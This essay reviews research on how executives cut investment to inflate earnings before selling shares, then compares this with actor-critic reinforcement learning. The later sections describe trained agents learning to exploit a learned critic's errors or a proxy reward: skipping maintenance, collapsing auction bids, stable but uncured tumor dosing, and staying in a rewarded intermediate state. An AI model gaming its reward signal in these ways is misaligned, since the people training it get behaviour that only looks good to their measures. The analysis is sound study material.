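Edmans and colleagues studied vesting because it gives executives a reason to sell that nobody chose with the current quarter's investment in mind. Most grants of shares and options take three to five years to vest fully, so the amount vesting in a given quarter depends mainly on decisions the board made years earlier. Executives tend to sell some of this equity at once, to spread their risk or to pay the tax due when shares vest. They know the date in advance, so they have time to prepare.

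New disclosure rules in 2006 made it possible to work out what vested, grant by grant. The sample covers 26,724 quarters at US companies, using pay data from 2006 to 2010. On average, $785,000 of a chief executive's equity vested in a quarter, though in 62% of quarters nothing did. The main test estimates β in

ΔIₜ = βVₜ + company, year and season effects + other controls

where ΔI is the change in investment since the previous quarter, as a fraction of the company's assets, and V is the value of the equity that vests. The company effects mean that the test compares quarters with more and less vesting at the same company. The other controls include the executive's other pay, age and tenure, and the company's cash, debt, recent share returns and apparent investment opportunities.

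The estimate of β was negative for all five measures of investment, which combined research and development (R&D) and capital spending in different ways. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, annual growth in investment was lower by 0.2% of assets. That is 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. The results were weaker when the test used the level of investment instead of its growth, perhaps because executives find it easier to put off hiring new researchers than to dismiss the ones they have.

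Other changes in the same quarters would also help an executive who wanted to sell. Companies issued more good news about their coming earnings, and analysts raised their forecasts. Companies became 4 percentage points more likely to beat the forecast by a cent a share or less, from a base of 11%, but no more likely to beat it by more than a cent. In quarters with good news, chief executives made 56% of their share sales within 15 trading days of the announcement, compared with the 33% expected if they had spread their sales evenly.

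Such news raised the share price by 2.5% on average, which added about $24,000 to the proceeds of a typical sale. That is a small reward for a chief executive, but Edmans and colleagues note that people have risked prosecution by trading on inside information for similar gains, and cutting investment is legal.

Boards might have timed the vesting to coincide with a decline in investment opportunities, which could also explain these results. But they would have had to predict the right quarter years ahead, and the results held when the researchers used only grants that were at least two years old. There was some evidence that investment recovered over the next three quarters, which suggests that companies had postponed some projects.

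Executives may instead have been cutting waste. If so, they would probably have reduced other costs too, but production costs, operating costs and sales growth did not change. The cuts were also larger at companies with fewer big shareholders, who have more reason to look beyond this quarter's earnings. These tests are indirect, because the data show how much a company invested but not whether the projects it dropped were good.

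### How investors respond

*Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013), an earlier version of the study, also tested whether investors are fooled. It sorted companies into thirds by how much of the chief executive's equity was vesting. When a company met or beat the analysts' forecast, its shares usually rose by about 2.5%, but the rise was 1.2 percentage points smaller with each step up from one third to the next. After a miss, shares usually fell by 3.6%, and each step up made the fall about half a percentage point smaller.

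Executives with more vesting equity beat earnings forecasts more often, yet their companies' shares did no better on average when earnings came out. Investors seem to suspect that an executive with shares to sell has inflated the earnings, and to give some credit to one who missed the forecast despite the temptation. This fits Stein's equilibrium, in which managers cut investment even though investors correct for the inflation. It weakens the view that an alert market is enough to prevent this behaviour.

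### An accounting rule that freed executives to sell

A change in accounting rules provides a sharper test. FAS 123-R, a standard adopted in 2004, made US companies deduct the value of stock options from their profits, including unvested options granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the charge on these old options by letting them vest immediately, and 723 companies did. According to Ladika and Sautner's *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, this removed 78% of the incentive that chief executives at these companies had from unvested equity.

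The companies that chose early vesting may have differed from others, so Ladika and Sautner relied on differences in when the rule took effect. It applied from each company's first financial year starting after June 15, 2005. A company whose year ended in December had to act by the end of 2005, while one whose year ended in March could wait until early 2006. Most companies had picked their year-end long before, for reasons unrelated to stock options. If early vesting causes cuts, companies with December year-ends should cut investment in 2005 and those with March year-ends in 2006.

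Ladika and Sautner found this pattern in both capital spending and R&D. The decline was $14 million at the median company that brought vesting forward. These companies then reported higher earnings and beat forecasts more often. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

According to an article on the Frankfurt School's blog, investment fell by 41% of its earlier average rate for a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options brought forward. The effect is likely to be bigger here than in an ordinary quarter, because executives could suddenly sell most of what they had been waiting to sell. But the size also depends heavily on the method. The draft by Ladika and Sautner (2014) measured capital spending relative to the industry average and estimated a decline of only $3 million, and its result for R&D could have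 been due to chance.

That draft also reported that companies that brought vesting forward did about 14% worse than the stock market over the next two years, after adjusting for risk. It presented this as a sign that shareholders eventually suffered. A $3 million cut could hardly explain such a large loss, so these companies probably had other problems.

Early vesting also meant that executives gave up less pay by leaving. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) found that it let departing chief executives keep 33% more options, and that voluntary departures rose from 5% to 21%. Some executives may therefore have cut investment because they expected to leave before it paid off, regardless of the share price in the meantime. This would still be a harm caused by shortening an executive's horizon, but through a different mechanism from inflating an estimate.

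### Buybacks and acquisitions

Neither study could observe what the dropped projects would have earned. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) looks instead at decisions that are easier to judge afterwards. When a company buys back its own shares, later returns show whether it bought them cheaply. An acquisition is usually so large that much of the company's later return probably depends on it.

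Both became slightly more common when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting. A one-standard-deviation increase raised the chance of a buyback in a given quarter by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 37.5%, and the chance of announcing an acquisition by 0.6 points, from 15.8%. The returns followed the same pattern in both cases:

| Change in annual return for one standard deviation more vesting equity | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
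|---|---|---|
| Two quarters around the event | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| First year afterwards | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year afterwards | −0.75% | −0.37% (could be chance) |

Returns were also lower in the third and fourth years after acquisitions, by 0.73% and 0.62%. Companies whose executives had more vesting equity later wrote down more of what they had paid, which suggests that some had paid too much.

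An acquisition by the software company Bazaarvoice shows how executives can profit from what investors do not know. Bazaarvoice bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Its executives had written to one another that the purchase would leave them with "literally, no other competitors". The analysts who praised the deal did not mention the legal risk. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal on competition grounds. Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews, and its shares fell below $7.

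The lower-than-usual returns after these events suggest that investors did not fully allow for executives' motives and were too optimistic for a year or more. That is hard to reconcile with how they reacted to earnings. Investors may discount good earnings from an executive who is about to sell shares, but think less about the same executive's reasons for a buyback.

The lower returns are better evidence of harm to a company's remaining shareholders than of waste. When a company pays too much for its own shares, the people who sold them gain what the remaining shareholders lose. In an overpriced acquisition, the other company's owners likewise gain much of what the buyer's shareholders lose. Edmans and colleagues found that the buybacks did not come from investment cuts, so the later returns are weak evidence about the projects in the vesting study. Short horizons also do not always lead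 to bad deals. Ladika and Sautner's 2014 draft cites Moqi Xu's study of chief executives' employment contracts, in which shorter horizons could lead to better acquisitions.

### Meeting the analysts' forecast

Analysts' earnings forecasts provide another way to look for inflation. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 80% of executives said they would cut spending on items such as R&D, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. If they do, companies that just met a forecast should have cut such spending more than those that just missed it.

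Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, made this comparison with data on about 1,500 US companies from 1990 to 2018. For every company that just missed its forecast, about 1.8 just met it, whereas luck alone should produce similar numbers on both sides. The two groups also differed in other ways:

| Outcome | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
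|---|---|
| Growth in R&D | 4.4 points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in capital spending | No clear difference |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23% lower |
| Pay of the chief executive and finance chief | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that either leaves within a year | 2.8 points lower |

US accounting rules help explain where the cuts fall. A company must subtract R&D from its profit immediately, but it spreads the cost of a new building over many years, so cancelling the building does little for this year's profit. The drop in patents suggests that companies did less research rather than just relabelling the expense.

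Terry warns that meeting a forecast does not cause these differences. A last-minute spending cut does less harm to healthy companies, so more of them end up just above the forecast. The comparison is good evidence that some companies manipulate their spending, but it doesn't reliably measure what this costs them.

Research on what happened next has had mixed results. According to the vesting study by Edmans and colleagues, Bhojraj and others (2009) found that when companies beat forecasts by cutting discretionary spending, their share prices rose, but the gains later reversed. This suggests that investors overvalued the extra earnings at first.

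A company can also meet a forecast by buying back shares. If it earns $99 million and has 100 million shares, it earns 99 cents a share. Buying back a million shares would raise that to a dollar, if we ignore the effect of spending the money. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016) studied buybacks made to meet forecasts. According to a paper on buybacks by Edmans and colleagues, which cites this study, the companies reduced employment and investment, but shareholder value and return on assets didn't fall. At least some of the investment they cut may have been worth little to shareholders.

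### The 2003 mutual fund scandal

Aghamolla and colleagues argue that cutting investment can show that a company is healthy. They tested this using an event unrelated to the companies they studied. In September 2003, US authorities began to expose mutual funds that had given favoured clients illegal advantages, such as letting them trade at that day's price after the market had closed. Other clients withdrew their money, so the funds had to sell shares. This pushed down the share prices of companies whose businesses had not changed.

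Companies in which these funds owned a larger stake were therefore more likely to have suffered only a temporary fall in their share price. If the signalling model is right, their managers had more reason to prove the company's strength by reporting high earnings. Aghamolla and colleagues looked at the three years on either side of the scandal. A company was 16.4 percentage points more likely to meet or narrowly beat its forecast by cutting R&D when the funds' ownership was one standard deviation higher. This is a very large effect, since the sample average was only 11.2%.

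Investors welcomed these results. Among companies in which the funds owned a large stake, the shares of those that met forecasts by cutting R&D did better at earnings announcements. They also did better over the next three years than the shares of similar companies that had probably suffered lasting damage. Investors did not respond this well to cuts at companies less exposed to the scandal.

The better long-run returns do not show that cutting R&D made these companies more valuable. In the model, the healthy companies are the ones that cut, and they would have outperformed damaged ones anyway. The study shows that investors can learn something from a cut, so a narrowly met forecast is not necessarily a sign of the waste that Stein's model describes.

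Both explanations can be true of the same company. Aghamolla and colleagues measured short-term pressure separately, using ownership by funds that had to publish their holdings more often from 2004. Companies under more pressure were more likely to meet forecasts by cutting R&D, and the scandal had a stronger effect on them.

### Private companies and quarterly reports

Private companies are a natural comparison because they have no daily share price to inflate. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), cited in a 2014 draft by Ladika and Sautner, found that public companies invest less than private ones and respond less to new investment opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as expected if managers were protecting earnings. But companies choose whether to be public, so the two groups may differ in ways that statistical adjustment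 can't remove.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has proposed a smaller change that would let public companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) counts more than 200,000 public comments on the proposal and cites an Ohio State University tracker that found 99% of them opposed it. Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, says it drew more opposition than any earlier federal rule proposal.

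The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute also objected, warning that the change would widen gaps in information and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, adds that giving companies a choice could make reporting less standardized. *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), an article by accounting scholars dated November 24, 2026, still called the change a proposal and argued that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

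Some evidence does suggest that frequent reporting encourages companies to cut investment. In 2004 the SEC made mutual funds publish their holdings every quarter instead of twice a year. Agarwal, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), cited by Aghamolla and colleagues, found that this made the companies these funds owned more shortsighted in their investment. However, that rule changed how often funds reported to their clients, while the SEC's current proposal would change how often companies report to investors.

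Executives would also have the same shares to sell if companies published two fewer reports a year. In the vesting study, executives raised expectations through voluntary announcements, which they could still make. Because luck averages out over time, investors may learn more from six months of profit than from three. They would then put more weight on each report, which in Stein's model increases the reward for inflating it, though companies would have fewer reports to inflate.

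### How much harm it does

The evidence that selling pressure leads companies to cut investment is fairly strong. The vesting study and the accounting study both found cuts, though they relied on different events and shared few assumptions. In ordinary times the effect seems modest, and some of the investment is only delayed. An executive with $785,000 vesting this quarter typically has more than $5 million still to vest, and so would lose money if the company were seriously damaged. The accounting change removed much of that incentive to protect the company and led to larger cuts.

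Critics of the idea that American business is shortsighted cite economy-wide data. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* notes that R&D spending has reached record levels. It also cites the economist Steven Kaplan on the high prices investors pay relative to current earnings, which suggest optimism about long-term growth. These figures make it hard to believe that companies have widely neglected long-term investment. But high prices are evidence of investors' patience, which Stein never doubted, and record R&D spending could still have been higher. The same paper cites surveys in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified.

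It is less clear whether the cuts hurt the owners. In Terry's model they do not, because managers enjoy running large research programs and would otherwise spend too much on them. Terry's estimates imply that a manager treats a dollar of R&D as if it cost about 91 cents. A board can correct for this by penalizing missed forecasts, because each extra dollar of R&D makes a miss more likely. The penalty also leads managers to cut useful research when they expect earnings to be close to the forecast, but on balance it raises the company's value by just over 1%.

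Cutting research still harms society in this model, because other companies build on the research and customers share in its benefits. Terry estimates that short-term pressure slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and that removing it would be worth about as much to households as a 1% rise in consumption. The cuts could therefore benefit owners, as the waste-cutting explanation holds, and still harm society.

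However, the gain to owners depends on the model's assumption that boards choose the amount of pressure that maximizes the company's value. If the pressure instead comes from investors who cannot see what managers do, as in Stein's model, the owners lose as well.

A study by Flammer and Bansal (2016) suggests that short-term pressure on executives hurts owners. According to Edmans and colleagues, it examined shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term results and found that these proposals improved companies' long-run performance. If boards had already set the pressure at the best level for owners, lengthening executives' horizons should not have helped.

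## Does a learned critic invite the same behaviour as a stock market?

A chief executive who cuts research before selling shares knows about the sale and how investors read the accounts. Training can produce similar behaviour in an AI agent that has no model of the critic. If skipping maintenance happens to raise the critic's forecast, training can make the agent skip it more often. As with managers, the danger depends on how much of the agent's reward comes from the forecast and on whether the critic's inputs show what the agent did.

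### How the actor and the critic learn

Actor-critic training runs in a cycle. The actor acts for a while under its current policy, and the training program records each state, action and reward. The critic forecasts the value of every recorded state. For each action, the program calculates the advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic had forecast. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Finally, it refits the critic to what happened and repeats the cycle with the updated actor.

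The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the actor learns from the advantage instead of the raw return. A reward of 5 may be excellent on a congested network and terrible on an easy one, so it is compared with the critic's forecast. But the critic has to predict how well the current actor will do, so the correct forecast shifts as the actor changes. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes this shift and adds that the critic's errors can bias the actor when the actor's updates rely on forecasts of later rewards.

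A number between 0 and 1, written λ (lambda), sets how far they rely on them. The λ-return is a weighted average of the agent's cut-off pay for every possible number of steps *n*:

G^λ = (1 − λ)(G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …) + λᵀ⁻¹G

Here G⁽ⁿ⁾ is *n* real rewards followed by a forecast, T is the number of steps left, and G is the full return. The sum in brackets stops one step before the end. With only two steps and no discounting, the formula reduces to

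R₁ + (1 − λ)V(S₁) + λR₂

The first reward always counts in full. After that, the critic's forecast has weight 1 − λ and the realized reward has weight λ.

### Skipping maintenance in two steps

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. An agent runs a machine for two steps. In the first step, it can skip maintenance, which raises the immediate reward by 1 and lowers the final reward by 2. The machine also has a hidden quality *q*, which adds 4*q* to the final reward. The critic's only input is a reading equal to *q* plus random noise, plus 1 if the agent skipped maintenance. Both *q* and the noise average zero and have the same variance.

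Suppose the agent has always maintained the machine so far. On average, half of any unusual reading comes from quality and half from noise. When the reading is 1, the expected *q* is therefore 0.5 and the expected final reward is 2, so the critic learns to forecast twice the reading.

Now the agent tries skipping. It earns 1 immediately, and the reading rises by 1, which raises the forecast by 2. Skipping looks worth +3, although it is really worth 1 − 2, or −1. In the λ-return, the apparent gain is

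1 + (1 − λ) × 2 + λ × (−2) = 3 − 4λ

This is positive whenever λ is below 0.75, and training then teaches the agent to skip. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen for the example, so it can't be used to infer which λ is safe elsewhere.

The manager's income in Stein's model has the same form, with the fraction of shares sold in place of 1 − λ. An agent trained with λ at 0.75 is like a manager who sells a quarter of their shares and keeps the rest until the results are known. However, the developer chooses λ, while a manager may have to sell because of a takeover.

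In a long task, the agent in effect sells part of its stake in the real rewards at every step. With λ at 0.95, a common setting, it sells 5% of what remains each time, leaving less than half after 14 steps and about 0.6% after 100. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about language models, which often receive one reward at the end of a very long answer. Almost none of that reward reaches the early words directly. A λ close to 1 therefore protects against slow damage only if the damage starts to show in the critic's forecasts while the agent still has a stake.

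### What refitting corrects

Refitting the critic can correct its average forecast, since the final rewards soon turn out lower than it predicted, but this may not solve the problem. Suppose the agent now always skips maintenance, the reading averages 1, and the final reward averages −2. The old critic would forecast +2 on average. The refitted critic forecasts twice the reading minus 4, which is right on average.

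But the reading is as informative about quality as it was before, so each extra point still adds 2 to the forecast. If the agent went back to maintaining the machine, it would give up 1 now and the forecast would fall by 2, so skipping maintenance still looks better by 3. The critic would forecast an average final reward of −4 for a maintained machine, when the true average is 0.

Refitting has corrected the level of the forecasts but not how much they change when the agent changes the reading. The same is true of the forecasts made by Stein's investors, so the share price falls if a firm reports honestly for one year.

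Unlike Stein's managers, AI agents often vary their actions at random during training, so the critic can learn from both maintained and unmaintained machines. This helps only a little. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1 and the agent skips maintenance half the time, the slope of the best straight-line forecast falls from 2 to about 1.56. With λ at 0, skipping still looks worth about 2.56, because the critic cannot distinguish high readings caused by skipping from other high readings.

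The problem disappears if the critic's input includes whether the agent skipped maintenance and the critic has learned from examples of both. Skipping makes the reading a point too high, which adds 2 to the forecast. The critic then subtracts 4, 2 to cancel that error and 2 for the later loss, so its forecast is 2 lower than for a maintained machine. Skipping appears to be worth 1 − 2 = −1, whatever the value of λ.

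Developers can often give the critic this information, especially in a simulation, where the critic can receive the complete state while the actor receives only part of it. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) proves that this removes the error that arises when different situations look the same to the agent, but the error in fitting the actor's update to the better-informed critic may grow.

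The distinction between level and slope also matters for agents that learn from a model of their environment. In *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2021) train such a model to give the correct direction for changing the actor, rather than to predict everything as accurately as possible. They note that a self-driving car deciding whether to stop at a red light does not need to predict how the leaves on the trees will move.

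### How training finds the critic's mistakes

Even a critic with full information makes errors, and an actor that follows its ratings tends to favour actions that the critic rates too highly. Researchers described this in 1993 for agents that choose the highest-rated action from a list. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* extended the argument in 2018 to actors that change gradually.

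Training makes a small change to the actor that follows the critic's ratings. A second small change would follow the true values, which nobody knows in practice. The critic must rate the first change at least as highly as the second, say 105 against 103. In truth, the second must be at least as good as the first, say 103 against 101. If the critic rates the second change correctly, as it does here, it must overrate the first unless the two are equally good. In this example, it overrates the first by 4.

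Bootstrapping then spreads the error, because an overrated state raises the forecasts for the states that lead to it. An overestimate of 0.1 at every step adds up to 10 when the discount factor is 0.99. The 2018 paper tested for this on two simulated robots, a hopper and a walker, by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the actor then received. The critic clearly overestimated those returns.

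Its remedy was to train two critics and use the lower of their forecasts as the target for both:

R + γ min(Q₁, Q₂)

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the two critics' ratings of the actor's next action. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, an actor that follows the first critic almost always settles on an action rated 110. A second, independent critic would be equally likely to rate that action 90 or 110, so the lower of the two ratings averages 100, the action's true value. In practice the two critics learn from the same data, so their errors overlap. The lower rating can also be too low, but according to the paper this is much less harmful, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error.

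### Remedies in use now

*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, says that taking the lower of two forecasts is still widespread. *ADDQ* (2025) proposes a different correction but reports that it performs far worse on simulated robots than taking the lower forecast. The paper also mentions more refined ways to control overestimation, including TQC.

But caution can hold an agent back. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaced the lower of two forecasts with their average or the higher one, and small actors often learned better. On some tasks they did better than a full-sized actor trained in the usual way.

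Other methods vary the amount of caution. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lowers the critic's target in proportion to its uncertainty. *CARE-VI* (2026) uses the disagreement between critics, calibrated separately for each candidate action, to estimate how reliable a forecast is.

Eliminating overestimation does not guarantee a better agent. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) compared critics' forecasts with actual returns on four simulated walking tasks. The paper's method almost never overestimated, but TQC achieved higher returns on the humanoid task despite overestimating more often. The paper's method also had the least accurate forecasts on three of the tasks, yet it achieved the highest returns on one of them and the second highest on another. As the paper notes, adding the same amount to every action's rating, which is again an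 error in level, makes the forecasts less accurate without changing which action looks best.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

An agent that keeps acting in the world will eventually try the actions its critic overrates, and the poor results will help correct the critic. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) explains how errors can then build on one another.

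If the records always lead the critic to the same errors, those errors act as extra rewards:

estimated value = true value + expected discounted sum of the errors met along the way

With each round of training, the actor gets better at collecting these false rewards. It moves toward actions that rarely appear in the records, where the critic's errors are likely to be largest. The program then refits the critic to the same records, starting from its previous estimates, so the errors carry over to the next round.

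To test this explanation, Brandfonbrener and colleagues took policies from various points in training and fitted new critics to separate records. The new critics also became less accurate as the policies moved away from the recorded behavior, but they did not share the original critic's tendency to overestimate. This is good evidence of selection, since an actor can exploit only the errors of the critic it trained against.

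One recommendation is to estimate the value of the policy that produced the records, improve on that policy once, and stop. With records from a moderately skilled policy for a simulated hopper, this scored 83, compared with 54 when the actor and critic kept updating each other. But with records of random actions by a simulated cheetah, stopping after one improvement scored only 7, compared with 16 for repeated updates. Random records cover more kinds of action, so the critic has fewer large errors for the actor to exploit, and a single improvement on random behaviour still leaves a weak policy.

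### Critics that misled their actors

Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to solve competition mathematics problems with long chains of reasoning, but its answers became shorter and its scores fell. A program checked the answers using fixed rules that did not favor short ones. The problem came from the critic, which the researchers had started from a reward model, as is common practice. The reward model had learned to score only finished answers, and it gave lower scores to incomplete ones. The critic's forecast therefore tended to rise as the answer went on, which made the advantages of early words too large. They argue that this pushed the model to write less.

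They first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy, then fitted it to full returns while the actor kept λ at 0.95. The score on a US mathematics competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0. They also write that the actor's λ-return can use any critic without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the forecast subtracted as a baseline. The forecasts that replace later rewards remain, and in the maintenance example they make skipping look good.

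*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studied agents in a simulated advertising auction. In each of five rounds, the agent bids against an opponent who always bids 5. It pays whenever it wins, and receives the value of the advertising at the end. With one setting, the actor-critic agent improved in all three runs, then started to bid below 5, won nothing and never recovered.

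The researchers repeated one of these runs and examined the critic near the collapse, with two bids left. Under the agent's current policy, a bid just below 5 was worth about 10, and a bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic's forecasts implied values of about 0 and −5, which ranked the lower bid higher. The forecasts included the cost of winning but almost none of the payment that would follow.

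The critic put both values far too low, so the agent was following a bad forecast rather than exploiting an inflated one. Agents that learned from realized returns also collapsed under the simplest settings, so the critic was not the only cause of collapse. But once the researchers limited the size of updates and smoothed the policy's output, those agents kept high rewards at two settings where the actor-critic agent still collapsed in five of six runs.

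In *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026), an agent chooses drug doses for a simulated tumor that contains both drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. A cure means keeping the tumor below 5% of its maximum size for 200 days, with resistant cells in the minority. Dimitrov and Spigler designed a schedule that waits for the resistant cells to dwindle, gives a full dose, and then holds a low maintenance dose. An agent trained to imitate this schedule achieved a cure in all 30 test runs.

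They then continued its training with an actor-critic method, and the cure rate fell to 0% within 1,000 updates. The same happened when they used a method that takes the lower of two critics' forecasts, and when they penalized the agent for departing from the schedule it had imitated. The agent settled on treatment that kept the tumor stable without curing it, which could have looked like success if there had been no curative schedule to compare it with.

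In 96% of states along the path to a cure, the critic rated the failed agent's dose above the curative dose. The gap was largest in the maintenance phase, when the dose has to be precise. Dimitrov and Spigler describe this as consistent with the critic having caused the collapse, but not as proof. A critic rates an action assuming that the current actor will choose all the later ones. If that actor will never complete the cure, a single correct dose may be worth little, and the critic's ranking could be right. The auction study is more convincing on this point because it compared the critic's forecasts with what the same policy would actually earn.

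### How far an imperfect forecast can mislead

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general result about world models, which predict what state will follow each action. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. When an agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. So a model that wrongly rates some policies as equal, but not all, must also put some pair in the wrong order. This holds even if we consider only nearly optimal policies.

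The proof starts from some policy and considers small changes to it. If a change raises the predicted return and lowers the actual return, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. The harder part is to show that if no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be identical.

A second theorem limits the size of a reversal, which may be too small to matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability of what happens next. If one policy scores higher in the model and another scores higher in reality, the two margins cannot both exceed a certain limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, that limit is about 0.09, out of a highest possible return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 9 out of 100. The same small error can therefore mislead an agent much more when the agent looks further ahead.

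These theorems do not strictly apply to critics, because a critic's forecasts need not match the values in any possible environment. They also show only that reversed pairs exist, and training might never lead an agent from the better policy to the worse one.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, report a case where an agent apparently did not exploit errors in its learned critic. The agent plans by adjusting its next few actions to raise the return that a learned world model and critic predict, so it should be good at finding their errors. But on a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright, predicted and actual returns stayed close across three training runs. They suggest this was because the agent looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, which gave it a chance to correct mistakes.

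The researchers found larger errors when they trained agents to make a simulated dog run. One agent's critic overestimated value early in training and underestimated it later, so selection cannot be the whole explanation. In a related agent with five critics, the episodes in which the critics disagreed most tended to have the lowest returns. Developers could use this disagreement as a warning, though it would not reveal an error that all the critics share.

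### Where the comparison breaks down

Investors lose money when they overpay for shares, so they have a reason to find out what managers are hiding. A critic has no interests, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a learned measuring instrument, not a second agent. Nothing makes it look for a missing maintenance log. A program in Baum's economy would go bankrupt if its forecasts were bad, but a critic does not. But a developer can add the log to the critic's inputs, while shareholders have to rely on what managers disclose.

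Training also refits the critic constantly, and the actor cannot cash out early. A manager may have sold their shares years before the machines fail, but if an agent keeps acting, the damage will appear in its later training data. Refitting on that data corrects errors that are linked to something the critic observes, but not the slope in the maintenance example, where the critic never observes which machines the agent neglected.

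The biggest difference is that a critic need not affect which actions the agent learns to favor. When λ is 1, the advantage is the realized return minus the critic's forecast for the state in which the agent acted:

G − V(s)

The forecast is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it works as a baseline. As Kumar and colleagues note, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates less erratic. In the maintenance example, the agent would learn that skipping is worth −1, even if the critic has no information about the maintenance.

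Developers often train language models this way, and some methods have no critic and instead compare several answers to the same question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show how poor a critic can be in this role. They estimated how a model's chance of success changed over the course of a mathematics answer by having it finish the answer many times from several points. Early in training, the critic got the direction of these changes right 50.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, and by the end only 45.9%. In one answer, the false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's forecast rose by about 4.

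A share price that moved like this would give managers useless incentives. The language model could still learn because each answer's realized result determined, on average, which way training pushed it. Better forecasts did help, since a critic designed to track these changes raised two models' overall mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points. In tests on a fixed actor, however, the new critic still got their direction right only about 53% of the time.

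Realized returns are noisier than forecasts, so the actor may need more training if λ is set to 1. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues kept the actor's λ at 0.95 while fitting the critic to full returns, and *VAPO* (2025) builds on this use of separate λ values. Training on full returns also requires the results to arrive in time, as they do for a mathematics answer but not for neglected machines that take years to fail.

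## What happens when estimated value is added up as if it were reward

In the maintenance example, the critic misled the agent because the critic had no information about what the agent had done. But an agent that collects the forecast itself as reward at every step can go wrong even when every forecast is right. Suppose parents pay a student each month in proportion to the student's chance of graduating if the student makes a reasonable effort. When the student is one exam short of a degree, that chance is close to 100%, so the monthly payment is close to the full amount. Passing the exam would end the payments, so the student earns the most by never taking it.

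### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues use a small example to show that even a small amount of this mistake can do serious harm. An agent moves among three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward, M. At each step the agent chooses to move or stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. In the intermediate state, the agent can stay as long as it chooses or move, which always takes it to the goal. From the goal it always returns to the common state, whichever action it chooses.

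With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step, the best possible result. The worst is to stay in the intermediate state and lose 1 at every step.

Now suppose the designer's reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +5 instead of −1, because being there is useful. Under this proxy reward, the full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 a step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 a step. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 in that state has the same effect.

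The designer has treated part of the state's value as reward. Marklund and colleagues define this conflation with the equation

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β v\*(s)

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the proxy, and v\* is the value of a state under the best policy. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1, and at β = 1 the proxy is pure value. The positive constant c rescales the proxy, and the constant k adds the same amount everywhere. Neither changes which policy earns the most per step. Because the task never ends, v\* measures only how far later rewards exceed or fall short of the best average, which is 0.97 here.

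If we set the value of the common state to 0, the intermediate state is worth about 97 and the goal about 99. The two are close because an agent in the intermediate state is one step away from collecting 100. Mixing a little value into the proxy therefore changes it a lot. At β = 0.06, the intermediate state's proxy reward is almost 5, and any β above about 0.02 makes the agent stay.

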